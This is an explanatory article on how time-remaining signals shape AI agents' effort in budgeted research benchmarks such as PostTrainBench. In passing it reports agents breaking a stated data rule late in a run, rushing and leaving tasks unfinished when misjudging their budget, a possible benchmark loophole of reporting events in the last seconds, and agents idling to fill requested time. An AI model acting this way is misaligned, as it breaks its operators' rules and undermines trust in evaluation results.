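# Time-remaining signals and how AI agents allocate effort in budgeted research evaluations

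## Budgets, clocks and what an agent can know about them

Researchers measure how well AI agents do research by giving an agent a task, a computer and a limited budget, then grading what it produced when the run ends. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read files and write code without human guidance. The task might be to improve a small language model or to build a predictor from a table of data. The budget might be ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU), an amount of text, a number of actions or a sum of money. A time-remaining signal is any information the agent receives during the run about how much of that budget it has used or has left.

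Evaluation designers differ in whether and how they tell agents how much time remains. This could matter a good deal, because an agent that can't find out it has only four hours left may start a training job that needs nine. Its low score would then reflect bad pacing as much as bad research, so it would be a misleading measure of research ability.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a run. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model takes in the prompt as tokens (short pieces of text encoded as integers) and produces more tokens in reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run a script, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the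 longer prompt back. If the reply is an ordinary message with no tool call, the loop ends.

The scaffold, which Bolin and others call a harness, is the software around the model. It can affect results substantially. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in the company's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, though the lower figure comes from a single run of the benchmark.

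Unless something outside the loop intervenes, a run ends when the model stops calling tools, so the agent decides how long it works. The model's only information about the run is what its prompt contains. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so on long runs the scaffold compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version. This may remove a budget that the agent read about in the first hour.

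The word "turn" can be confusing because it has two meanings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. In UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a turn is one call to the model. Bolin uses "turn" to mean the whole cycle from a user's request to the final reply, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. UK AISI's definition is more useful for counting budgets.

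### How a model learns what time it is

While a language model generates text, it has no access to its own speed or to the time that has passed since it began its reply, as Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*. Its training data contain plenty about how long tasks take people, and a scaffold can put the current time in the prompt. But the model cannot work out the elapsed time from the length of its output, because generation speed varies with how the model is run. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 20 seconds on a consumer GPU with a compressed model, and 8 seconds through a commercial service with network delay. Some providers now offer the same model at several speeds, which makes output length an even less reliable guide to elapsed time.

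Time that passes outside the model is just as hard for an agent to track. While a training job runs in the foreground, the scaffold waits and the model computes nothing. The job's output is the next thing added to the prompt, so a six-hour job looks the same to the model as a six-second one unless the output includes a duration.

Agents often have some way to tell how much time has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found time cues, such as tool-call durations and log timestamps, in every transcript they examined in *AgentTime*, a set of 222 tasks for studying how agents handle time. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also run a command that returns the time of day. But a clock only helps once the agent checks it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting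 from then, and answered at 15 minutes.

### Kinds of budget

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, divide budgets into internal ones, meaning the tokens that an agent's own computation consumes, and external ones, meaning what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or warehouse space. Evaluation software makes finer distinctions. These are the limits that UK AISI's Inspect can enforce:

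| Budget | What uses it up | What barely touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Everything, including queues | Nothing |
| Working time | Model calls and tool calls | Waiting for rate limits or shared resources |
| Tokens | Reasoning, replies and the text of prompts | A long training job that prints little |
| Turns | Each model call, long or short | A long job that one call launches |
| Messages | Each request, reply and tool result | The same long job |
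| Money | Tokens at the model's price | GPU rental |

UK AISI warns that its working-time meter can undercount because it misses some background work, and advises evaluators to always set a clock limit as well.

In research tasks, an agent can use many hours while generating few tokens. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight GPUs and 16 or 24 hours to improve a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. In the runs with usable time records, waiting for training jobs and submitting candidates for grading took between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, generated about 91,000 tokens per run on average, and its five runs lasted 57 hours in all. That is roughly 8,000 tokens an hour, or under three minutes of writing at the fastest speed in Garikaparthi's illustration. A token countdown would have changed little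 over those hours.

A run's cost also divides into model fees and GPU time. Rank and colleagues describe one PostTrainBench run that lasted 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. At their price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, the GPU would have cost between $23 and $28, so a cap on model fees alone would have covered only a small part of the total cost.

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts machine-learning tasks, where running the tools takes up most of the time, with ordinary reasoning tasks, where all of the time goes to generating text. An agent that thinks at length about a mathematics problem can use up a large token allowance while its GPU for experiments sits idle.

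A budget of "100,000 tokens" is ambiguous until someone specifies which tokens count. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a countdown feature in its Claude models, gives an example with three model calls. The model generates 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and receives tool results of 2,800 and 1,200 tokens between calls. Counting only output gives 15,000 tokens. Anthropic's countdown records 19,000, because it also counts each new tool result once but ignores history that the scaffold sends again. Counting every full prompt and reply gives about 35,800. The gap between these last two totals widens with each call because each prompt repeats the earlier history. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but evaluators can switch it to output alone or a weighted mix.

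The phrase "remaining budget" is also ambiguous. Suppose a run has a cap of B and has used Cₖ by the end of turn k. A meter can show B − Cₖ, the amount left. To plan, the agent also needs Rₖ, the amount the remaining work will use, which Lin and colleagues define as the run's eventual total minus Cₖ. The agent will finish within the cap only if Rₖ is no larger than B − Cₖ. A time-remaining signal gives the agent B − Cₖ, but the agent has to forecast Rₖ.

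### Hard limits and requested durations

A hard limit is a budget that the evaluator's software enforces by stopping the run. Evaluations score stopped runs differently. Inspect scores whatever output exists when the run stops. Lin and colleagues count a run that exceeds its token cap as a failure. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prediction tasks on tabular data with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, allows a small grace window and then marks the run as a timeout even if a submission file exists. Saving work early therefore gives some protection under Inspect's rule, but in TML-Bench it does not help unless the agent also stops in time.

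A requested duration is an instruction that the agent can follow or ignore. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko appended a sentence asking the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours, and let it return at any time. The only enforcement was an undisclosed cutoff at twice the longest duration they requested for that task. A hard limit allows an agent to finish early, but an agent given a requested duration departs from its instructions if it stops early or runs late.

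Anthropic's task budgets are a softer cap. The model sees a target and may exceed it if interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it. A separate parameter enforces a limit on each request by truncating the output.

A run may end before it reaches its time limit. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether models can construct efficient benchmarks, sets a 16-hour limit, but run times vary widely. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro run ended after about 4 hours 33 minutes under a rule that stops runs when progress stagnates. On another task, the same model asked to submit early and finished after about 7 hours 9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted after about 13 hours, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hit the limit during its second iteration. These are single runs, so it is unclear how typical the times are, but a countdown would presumably have been more useful in the run that hit the limit than in the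 one stopped for stagnation.

### Forms a signal can take

Designers can tell an agent about its budget in several ways, and can combine them.

- A single statement in the task text. Peng and colleagues put the time budget in the agent's instructions, with a reminder to reserve time for converting, validating and saving the final model. The number is correct at the start and goes stale at once, so the agent has to subtract elapsed time that it does not perceive.
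- A timer that the agent may call, such as the script in PostTrainBench. Ma and colleagues also supply one for reasoning tasks, and the model has to query it to avoid timing out. An agent that forgets to look gets nothing from it.
- A status line after every turn. The Budget Tracker, a plug-in for search agents, works this way, and Anthropic's countdown is a close relative that updates while the model is still generating.
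- A warning near the end. Inspect lets evaluation code read how much of a limit remains, which is all a scaffold needs to send a message at, say, 90%. By then the agent has already made its largest commitments.
- A message when the agent tries to stop. The standard agent in Inspect urges the model to continue, according to UK AISI. Such a message becomes a time-remaining signal only if it also carries the figure. It can reduce under-use (stopping well before the budget is spent), and it does nothing about overruns.

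In the ordinary loop, the model receives no such message while it waits on a foreground command. UK AISI partly addresses this by limiting the time for each command. Its example pairs a three-minute limit per command with a 15-minute limit on the whole attempt, so that one command cannot use up all the time.

The placement of the time signal also matters because providers reuse earlier computation only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin explains that Codex therefore appends a new message when its settings change mid-run instead of editing an old one. A scaffold that rewrote the remaining time at the top of every prompt would prevent this reuse. Anthropic warns developers that changing the remaining budget on each request has the same effect. If the developer's own code shortens the history (compaction), Anthropic's server has no record of how much the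 agent used before, so the developer has to pass the remaining amount along.

### What the agent has to decide

A time-remaining signal can improve a score only by changing what the agent does, most obviously the size of its next experiment. In one PostTrainBench run, after a training command timed out, the agent read 3 hours 57 minutes on the timer and cut its training set from about 203,000 examples to 20,000.

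An agent also has to decide when to abandon an approach. In VibeTraining-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a system that solved 7 of 50 validation tasks, then mistakenly trained several successors from random weights because a file path was wrong. Fixing the path raised the result from 0 to 12 of 50. If only an hour had been left, keeping the system that solved 7 might have been the better choice.

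Checkpointing, which means saving a result that evaluators could grade if the run ended at that moment, also takes time. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved its model only every 50 training updates to spend less time writing to disk. The agent also has to decide how large a wrap-up reserve to keep, which is the part of the budget it holds back for final evaluation, saving and submission. In VibeTraining-Bench, validation time counts against the budget, so an agent that trains until the last minute submits a model it has not checked. Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop.

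An agent's best strategy depends on which submission the evaluators grade. Suppose an agent submits versions with scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Its result is sₙ under final-submission grading and the highest of these scores under best-submission grading. Under best-submission grading, later submissions cannot lower the result, so the agent should submit something early and can then try risky experiments until the limit, losing only time if they fail. Under final-submission grading, a later submission can lower the result, so the agent has to keep a copy of its best work and leave enough time to restore it. It also has reason to stop once another experiment is more likely to hurt than help, or to run that experiment where it cannot overwrite the submission. Knowing the remaining time is therefore probably more useful under final-submission grading, though both rules penalize an agent that has submitted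 nothing by the limit.

Rank and colleagues grade the model that the agent leaves at the end. Peng and colleagues let the agent choose one of its versions using validation scores, then grade that version once on a hidden test. This choice matters because later versions are often worse. On a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 13 of 50 on its third attempt, then 8 and 9 on the next two, and went back to the third. An agent that keeps its old versions and has time to restore one can get much of the benefit of best-submission grading.

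Validation scores are an imperfect guide to hidden-test scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% on validation in a mathematics task and 50.8% on the hidden test, though some of that drop may be because the two sets used questions from different years of the same competition. Keeping the best of many hidden-test scores would also introduce bias, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the quality of the work. Grading only once avoids this bias. It also means the test partly measures how the agent chooses its submission and how much time it sets aside for choosing.

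## When knowing the remaining time should help: a simple model

An agent with a fixed budget has to get the best score it can without spending more than the budget allows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, stated this formally for agents that answer questions by searching the web. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action in any situation, that solves this problem:

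maximise E[1{ŷ = y}] subject to cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every tool i

Here ŷ is the agent's answer, y is the correct answer, cᵢ is the number of times the agent uses tool i on a question, and bᵢ is the limit on cᵢ. The term 1{ŷ = y} equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the share of questions the agent gets right. The limit applies to each question separately, so an agent can't save searches from an easy question for a hard one.

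Liu, Wang and colleagues chose to limit tool calls because the number of calls determines how much outside information a search agent can reach. They also think a sensible token limit is hard to set in advance for tasks with many steps. For a research task with time limit B, the natural equivalent is to maximise the expected score subject to T ≤ B, where T is the elapsed time.

Formulations differ in how they penalize overruns. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pay for each tool use. They score an answer by its quality if total spending stays within the budget and give it 0 otherwise. TML-Bench's timeout rule is similar, and Inspect's rule is more lenient.

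### The remaining budget as part of the situation

The limit applies to the whole run, but an agent chooses one action at a time. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, therefore treat the remaining budget as a variable that changes at each step: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − C(aₜ), where C(aₜ) is the cost of the action at step t. The best expected final score V then depends on both the state of the work, s, and the budget left, b:

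V(s, b) = max{ S(s), maxₐ E[V(s′, b − C(a))] }

The agent can stop and receive S(s), the score of its current work s, or take an action a, which uses C(a) of the budget and changes the work to s′. If the action overruns the budget, the run ends, and the evaluator's rule for runs that exceed the budget determines what the agent receives.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent that observes s but not b can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, so it has to treat them alike. In their simplest example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point and then loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is the last does best never to jump.

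In another of their examples, a car behind a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the attempt. Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% for overtaking on both steps.

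The gain from a signal in this example is tiny. If one step and two steps are equally likely, an agent that knows which it faces succeeds 85% of the time on average. An agent that doesn't know should overtake immediately, and succeeds 84% of the time. In general, the signal's value is how much better an agent does on average by picking the best action for each amount of time left than by picking the single action that does best on average. For an agent that decides perfectly, this difference is never negative. If a signal lowers a real agent's score, the agent must be using the information badly or giving something up to get it.

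*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes an experiment based on this idea. Negotiating agents learn at the start that they have 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and some also see the remaining seconds at every turn. If agents could track time by themselves, seeing the remaining time should make little difference. Another group is reminded of the total at every turn but not told the time remaining, which helps separate the effect of knowing the remaining time from the effect of repeated mentions of a deadline.

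### Three conditions for a signal to help

A time-remaining signal can raise the score only if the time budget binds, the best action depends on how much time is left, and the agent can estimate how long its actions take.

A budget binds when it forces the agent to give up work it would otherwise have done. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the budget did not bind. Each agent could check its remaining tokens, external computing allowance and time at any moment, so better information about what remained would probably not have changed much. Both spent less than half of their API budget (the money for calling models), and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar pattern on machine-learning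 engineering tasks, where agents with a 12-hour budget used far less than 12 hours on average.

A signal may still help an agent that leaves budget unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary search agents, which had no information about how many searches they had left, stopped early because they judged their answer sufficient or were stuck. A signal could help such an agent by showing that it has enough searches left to continue.

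A limit can also change what an agent does without ever stopping it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models between 4 and 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, and 91% of attempts ended with the agent's own final submission. When the researchers varied the limit, the Claude models stopped at about the same share of the time they had, so a shorter limit made them stop sooner even though they had time left. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a limit has no effect just because few runs reach it.

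The best action often doesn't depend on the budget left. In the PostTrainBench run where the agent cut its training set after a timeout, the agent later tried to evaluate its new model and got an error because a configuration file was missing. It had to download the file whether it had three hours left or thirty minutes, so a countdown could not have improved that choice.

In that run, the agent knew how much time was left but not how long its job would take. According to the record that Rank and colleagues published, the agent read 9 hours 59 minutes on the timer near the start, then launched its first training run. The command timed out after 5 hours 43 minutes, at 38% complete, with an estimated nine hours still to go. The job needed nearly 15 hours, so it could never have finished in time. Each training step took about 2.1 seconds, so the agent could have found this out in under four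 minutes by timing the first 100 steps.

### The launch decision

For example, an agent might have four hours left and want to keep half an hour for final evaluation and saving. That leaves 3.5 hours for a training run that it estimates will take two hours, so the run fits if it takes at most 3.5 / 2 = 1.75 times the estimate. The chance of that depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are.

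Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measure estimates by their deviation D, the typical factor by which an estimate misses in either direction (a geometric mean, so 1 is perfect). We assume that the logarithm of actual time over estimated time follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.798σ, so ln D ≈ 0.798σ and σ ≈ ln D / 0.798. The chance that the run fits is Φ(ln 1.75 / σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

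- With D = 2.9, σ = 1.065 / 0.798 = 1.33. Then z = 0.560 / 1.33 = 0.42, and the run has about a 66% chance of finishing in time.
- With D = 1.2, σ = 0.182 / 0.798 = 0.23. Then z = 0.560 / 0.23 = 2.4, and the chance is over 99%.

These figures are illustrative. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed by a typical factor of 2.9 in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, but they were more often too high than too low, so the run would probably be safer than 66%. The 1.2 used here for a good forecaster is how closely the same model kept to a requested duration, which is a different skill.

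The same calculation for other amounts of time left shows why a signal is more useful to an agent that estimates well. Each row keeps the half-hour reserve and the two-hour estimate:

| Time left | Time available for the run | Chance of finishing, D = 2.9 | Chance of finishing, D = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 66% | 99% |
| 2.5 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 30% | 0.1% |

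When the good forecaster learns that 1.5 hours remain rather than four, its chance of success drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The poor forecaster's chance falls only from 66% to 30%, so the same information is a much weaker guide to what it should do.

A poor forecaster should also lean towards smaller experiments. With four hours left, a run it expects to take one hour has about an 83% chance of finishing, and a run it expects to take two hours has about a 66% chance. If an unfinished run is worth nothing, and ignoring any use of the leftover time, the two-hour run is the better choice only if it would improve the score by at least 1.25 times as much (0.83 / 0.66). For a forecaster with D = 1.2, both runs would almost certainly finish, so even a slightly larger gain would justify the longer one.

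A run can also finish but fail. Liu, Tian and colleagues account for this with paid tools by dividing the price of each planned step by its estimated chance of success, assuming the agent will retry until the step works. Their software permits the next purchase only if the sum of these adjusted prices, multiplied by a risk factor γ, fits within the remaining budget. Applied to time, this rule counts a two-hour training run that works half the time as four hours. With 3.5 hours left, the agent should launch it only if γ is 0.875 or less.

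### Saving work and keeping a reserve

An overrun loses many more points if the agent has nothing else to submit. Suppose the agent already has a model that scores 30, and a new run would produce one that scores 40. If the new run overwrites the old model, or the agent hasn't yet put the old model into the form that evaluators grade, an overrun scores 0. With a 66% chance of finishing, launching the run yields an average of 0.66 × 40 ≈ 26 points, so the agent would do better to submit the old model and stop.

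Now suppose the agent saves the old model first. Launching is worth 0.66 × 40 + 0.34 × 30 ≈ 37 points, because after an overrun the agent loses only that experiment and keeps its 30 points. Launching then beats stopping, however small the chance of success. If p is the chance of finishing, saving first adds (1 − p) × 30 points. That is about 10 points for the poor forecaster and 0.2 for the good one, so agents that estimate badly gain the most from saving early.

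Checkpointing has no such value under the reward that Liu, Tian and colleagues use, where any overrun scores 0.

Saving intermediate versions of the model during a training run further limits how much training is lost to a timeout. The PostTrainBench job that timed out used 57% of the ten-hour limit. An agent that saves a usable model every half hour would lose at most half an hour of training to such a timeout, though a partly trained model may score poorly.

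The half-hour wrap-up reserve in the example covers steps that can fail, as the evaluation with the missing configuration file did. The reserve only slightly lowers the poor forecaster's chance of finishing the run. With no reserve, the run could take up to twice its estimate and would have a 70% chance of finishing. That chance is 66% with a half-hour reserve and 62% with a full hour. An agent that already has a valid submission can keep a smaller reserve, since it only has to check the new version and swap it in.

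Li and colleagues enforce a reserve in software. If an agent has no answer when its tool calls run out, or when the fraction of its tokens remaining falls below a threshold, the software makes it answer from its most promising partial work.

### How a signal can lower the score

An ideal agent could ignore a countdown that didn't help, but a language model may react badly to one, for example by rushing. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its context window it had used. When the model estimated that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens. Cognition restored the model's normal behaviour by enabling a million-token window but capping use at 200,000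 tokens.

This suggests that an inaccurate sense of the budget caused the rushing, so an accurate signal might have reduced it. But an accurate signal could also cause rushing when the budget really is low. Cognition's account comes from adapting its own product, not from a controlled experiment.

Needless caution is the opposite problem. Liu, Tian and colleagues told models what each tool cost and how much they had spent, and concluded that the stronger reasoning models kept to the budget only by being too conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano stayed within budget on 88% of tasks but solved 49%. It solved 76% with planning software that checked each purchase in advance. Caution may not explain the whole gap, because the model spent more per task on average without the planner (38 units against 29) and so may also have bought the wrong tools. An overly cautious research agent might refuse the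 two-hour run with four hours left, even though it has a saved model and would lose little by trying.

A signal that shows unused time may also lead an agent to fill it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, some GPT-6 Astra runs appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. Sleeping doesn't lower the score, but it wastes money if rented hardware stays on. Continuing to edit finished work is riskier when only the final submission is graded, because a bad edit can lower the score.

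Knowing when a run ends also lets an agent tailor its behaviour to the ending. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot that could observe its remaining time, and it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. This would be a bad strategy if the robot had to keep hopping. Microsoft describes a similar loophole in a benchmark of 100 monitoring tasks, in which an agent must report when an event happens, such as a share price passing a threshold. An agent that knew when the simulation ended could report the event in the last few seconds whether or not it had happened. To penalise this, Microsoft included 20 tasks in which the event never happens.

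Checking the clock also uses tokens. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a science question on which Fable 5.1 needed only about 20 of the 75 seconds it was asked to spend, then checked the clock repeatedly until the 75 seconds were over. Each separate check requires another model call. With 100,000 tokens of history, one check adds about 100,000 tokens if the total counts every prompt, but only a few dozen if it counts only new text. A status line at the end of a tool result avoids the extra call, because the model has to read that result anyway.

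## How agents spend their time in research benchmarks

In long benchmarks, some agents stop hours before the limit and others are still working when time runs out. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that gave every agent the same information about time. It shows fairly well how agents spend a budget, but it is weak evidence on whether a time-remaining signal helps them, because no agents worked without the signal for comparison.

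### The set-up of PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench is the most useful case because it combines a real research task, a long time limit and a timer. Rank and colleagues give each agent a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions. The agent has to fine-tune the model (train it further) to score better on one named test. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science questions, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and test, and the other agents once.

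An agent starts with no training code or data, but it can use the internet. It has ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and must save its best model in a named folder. An agent gets the base model's score if it submits no model or breaks the rules, for example by training on the test questions. Another language model reads the agent's code to look for violations.

The agent's instructions contain one rule about time, which gives the ten-hour maximum and the command for the timer script. The agent is not asked to use all ten hours. The prompt includes a suggestion to test on fewer questions during development, which saves time.

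Rank and colleagues give Claude Code one extra instruction, to make sure every process has finished before it writes its last message. Claude Code can run jobs in the background and may wrongly assume they will continue after it stops. An agent that makes this mistake could lose a training job even with hours left in its time budget.

Agents can also lose track of their instructions. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. After about seven hours and several failed attempts at training, it used the service to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. The line about the timer is in the same instructions, so an agent could lose it in the same way, although Rank and colleagues don't report a case of this.

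### How long the agents worked

Most agents stopped well before ten hours. According to the March 2026 version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours, and GPT-5.2 also left much of its time unused. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly. The text describes GPT-5.2 as the best agent, but Claude Opus 4.6 leads the results in the same version, with 23.2% to GPT-5.2's 21.4%, so that passage probably predates the newest results.

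The most precise figures come from an experiment on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Rank and colleagues ran two OpenAI models in Codex at different settings:

| Agent | Reasoning effort | Average run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 h 29 min | 17.2% |
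| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 min | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 h 39 min | 17.8% |

Maxim AI, which sells software for testing AI systems, has written that only GPT-5.1 Codex Max consistently used the full budget. The figures above contradict this, since the model's runs averaged about four hours at its default setting (medium) and five and a half at the highest, both less than half of the limit. Some runs lasted much longer, including the one in which it broke the data rule after seven hours.

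Agents that stopped early also tried fewer things. GPT-5.3 Codex usually wrote one or two versions of its training script per task, while Opus 4.6 wrote between three and eight or more. Both mostly stuck to fine-tuning on example answers and used their extra attempts to vary the data and settings. Many runs by Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ended early, after 30 minutes to three hours, without a valid model to submit.

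When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents still often stopped before ten hours, so the researchers abandoned the experiment.

Rank and colleagues also report that, within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher, and they suggest that getting agents to use their full time could raise scores. The Codex results loosely fit this pattern. GPT-5.3 Codex scored lowest in the table at 53 minutes, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored highest at about four hours. But at high effort, GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked for five and a half hours and scored lower. It used almost twice as many tokens, so it had to compact its history more often. Rank and colleagues believe this explains the lower score, but they did not test that explanation.

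Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the average score on PostTrainBench reflects broad post-training competence. The score also depends on when each agent decides to stop, so an agent that gives up after 53 minutes may score below its ability.

### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, trained Google's small model Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent's first training job timed out, and the agent used nearly all of its allotted time.

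The agent began by writing a seven-item to-do list, reading the timer and checking that it had the right GPU. It tested the untrained model on 20 questions and got 0%. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a training script, with a filter to remove examples that resembled the test questions. This preparation took about 20 minutes, according to the agent's timer readings.

Next it launched the job that timed out, which was meant to make two passes over its full training set. With just under four hours left, it switched to a single pass over 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at once). After this job finished, the agent fixed the missing configuration file that had stopped its evaluation, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 questions.

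At the next reading, 48 minutes were left. The agent did one more training run, with two passes over 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. It copied the resulting model into the submission folder and stopped.

The last job was risky given the evidence the agent had. The first job processed about 7.5 examples per second, and at that speed two passes over 30,000 examples would take about 2 hours 13 minutes. The agent must have made training much faster, perhaps through the larger batch, and may have known from its second job that it was faster. The published record doesn't include the speed of either later job.

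The times in the record also don't quite match. When the timer showed 48 minutes left, 9 hours 12 minutes had passed. Rank and colleagues report that the whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes, which leaves eight minutes for training, evaluation and copying. To fit, training would have had to run about 17 times as fast as in the first job, even if evaluation took no time. More likely, the timer and the reported total measure slightly different things.

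It is unclear how much the agent risked on the last job, because the condensed record shows only one copy into the submission folder, at the very end. If the agent had not saved the 28.7% model there earlier, an overrun would have left it with the base model's score, which was close to zero. If it had already saved that model, it risked only the time spent on the last job.

The timer probably helped in this run, but the record isn't enough to tell by how much. The agent read the timer before its first launch and still started a job that could not finish. It later cut the data after both a timeout and a timer reading, and in its comment it gave the timeout as the reason. It might have made the same cut without a timer, although it would have had less idea how much to cut.

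This run may also overstate the agent's usual performance. It scored 37.3%, while Opus 4.5 averaged 29.3% on HumanEval across the four base models.

### Natural runtimes on ProgramBench

In PostTrainBench, the ten-hour limit might affect when an agent stops. ProgramBench gives a better idea of natural runtime, meaning how long an agent works without a time limit or a requested duration. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way.

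GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the task was. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, ran for a median of 93 minutes. Opus 5 also did better, at 96.8% to Sol's 82.0%.

An earlier pair of models differed even more in time but less in score. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes (range 10 to 177), and its programs passed 65.1% of the tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes (range 5 to 38), and its programs passed 60.5%. Opus 4.8 took nearly five times as long and scored 4.6 percentage points higher. These agents had to estimate their runtime before they started, which may have affected how long they worked.

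Tool speed and model speed don't explain the difference in time, because more than 80% of the time went to thinking and writing, and both models generate text at broadly similar speeds. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, since GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Natural runtime therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, so an evaluator who changes the scaffold may change when the agent stops.

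Most of Opus 5's runs would reach a one-hour limit, because its median run takes 93 minutes, but few of Sol's would. With a countdown, Opus 5 would see that it needed to hurry, while Sol would mostly see that it had time to spare. Runs without a countdown can't show whether Sol would use that time well.

### Runs that reach the limit

Agents use far more of their time when a task has a definite end point that they struggle to reach. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks. The agents worked in a command-line terminal, mostly in the same scaffold. Only some tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment, are research in the sense of PostTrainBench. Others include repairing a data pipeline, advising on a company buyout and playing chess.

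The grader divides each task into parts and gives a score between 0 and 1 based on the state of the agent's files and programs at the end. A run counts as solved at 0.95 or above. An agent can therefore get partial credit by leaving unfinished work in a usable state, so time management is valuable even when the agent can't complete the task.

Only 50 of the 782 runs solved their task. Li and colleagues sorted 660 unsolved runs by how they ended:

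- In 518 runs (79%), the agent was still working when the limit expired.
- In 124 runs (19%), the agent stopped by itself.
- The other 18 runs ended in a software error.

The breakdown should total 732 unsolved runs, but 72 are missing, and the paper gives no reason. The main finding holds even if none of the missing runs timed out, since time-outs would still account for 71% of unsolved runs. If all of them timed out, the share would be 81%.

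Several models had recorded run times averaging a little over 90 minutes per task, which could include setup or grading time. But Hy3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, averaged 176 minutes, so the limit may not have applied to all of its runs in the same way.

Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is budgeting a long task, because agents take many correct steps but can't turn them into a finished product in time. Time-outs alone don't establish this, since even an agent that paces itself perfectly will time out if it needs more time than the limit allows. The runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. A countdown might have helped these agents finish individual parts and collect partial credit, but it seems unlikely to have turned many of the runs into solutions.

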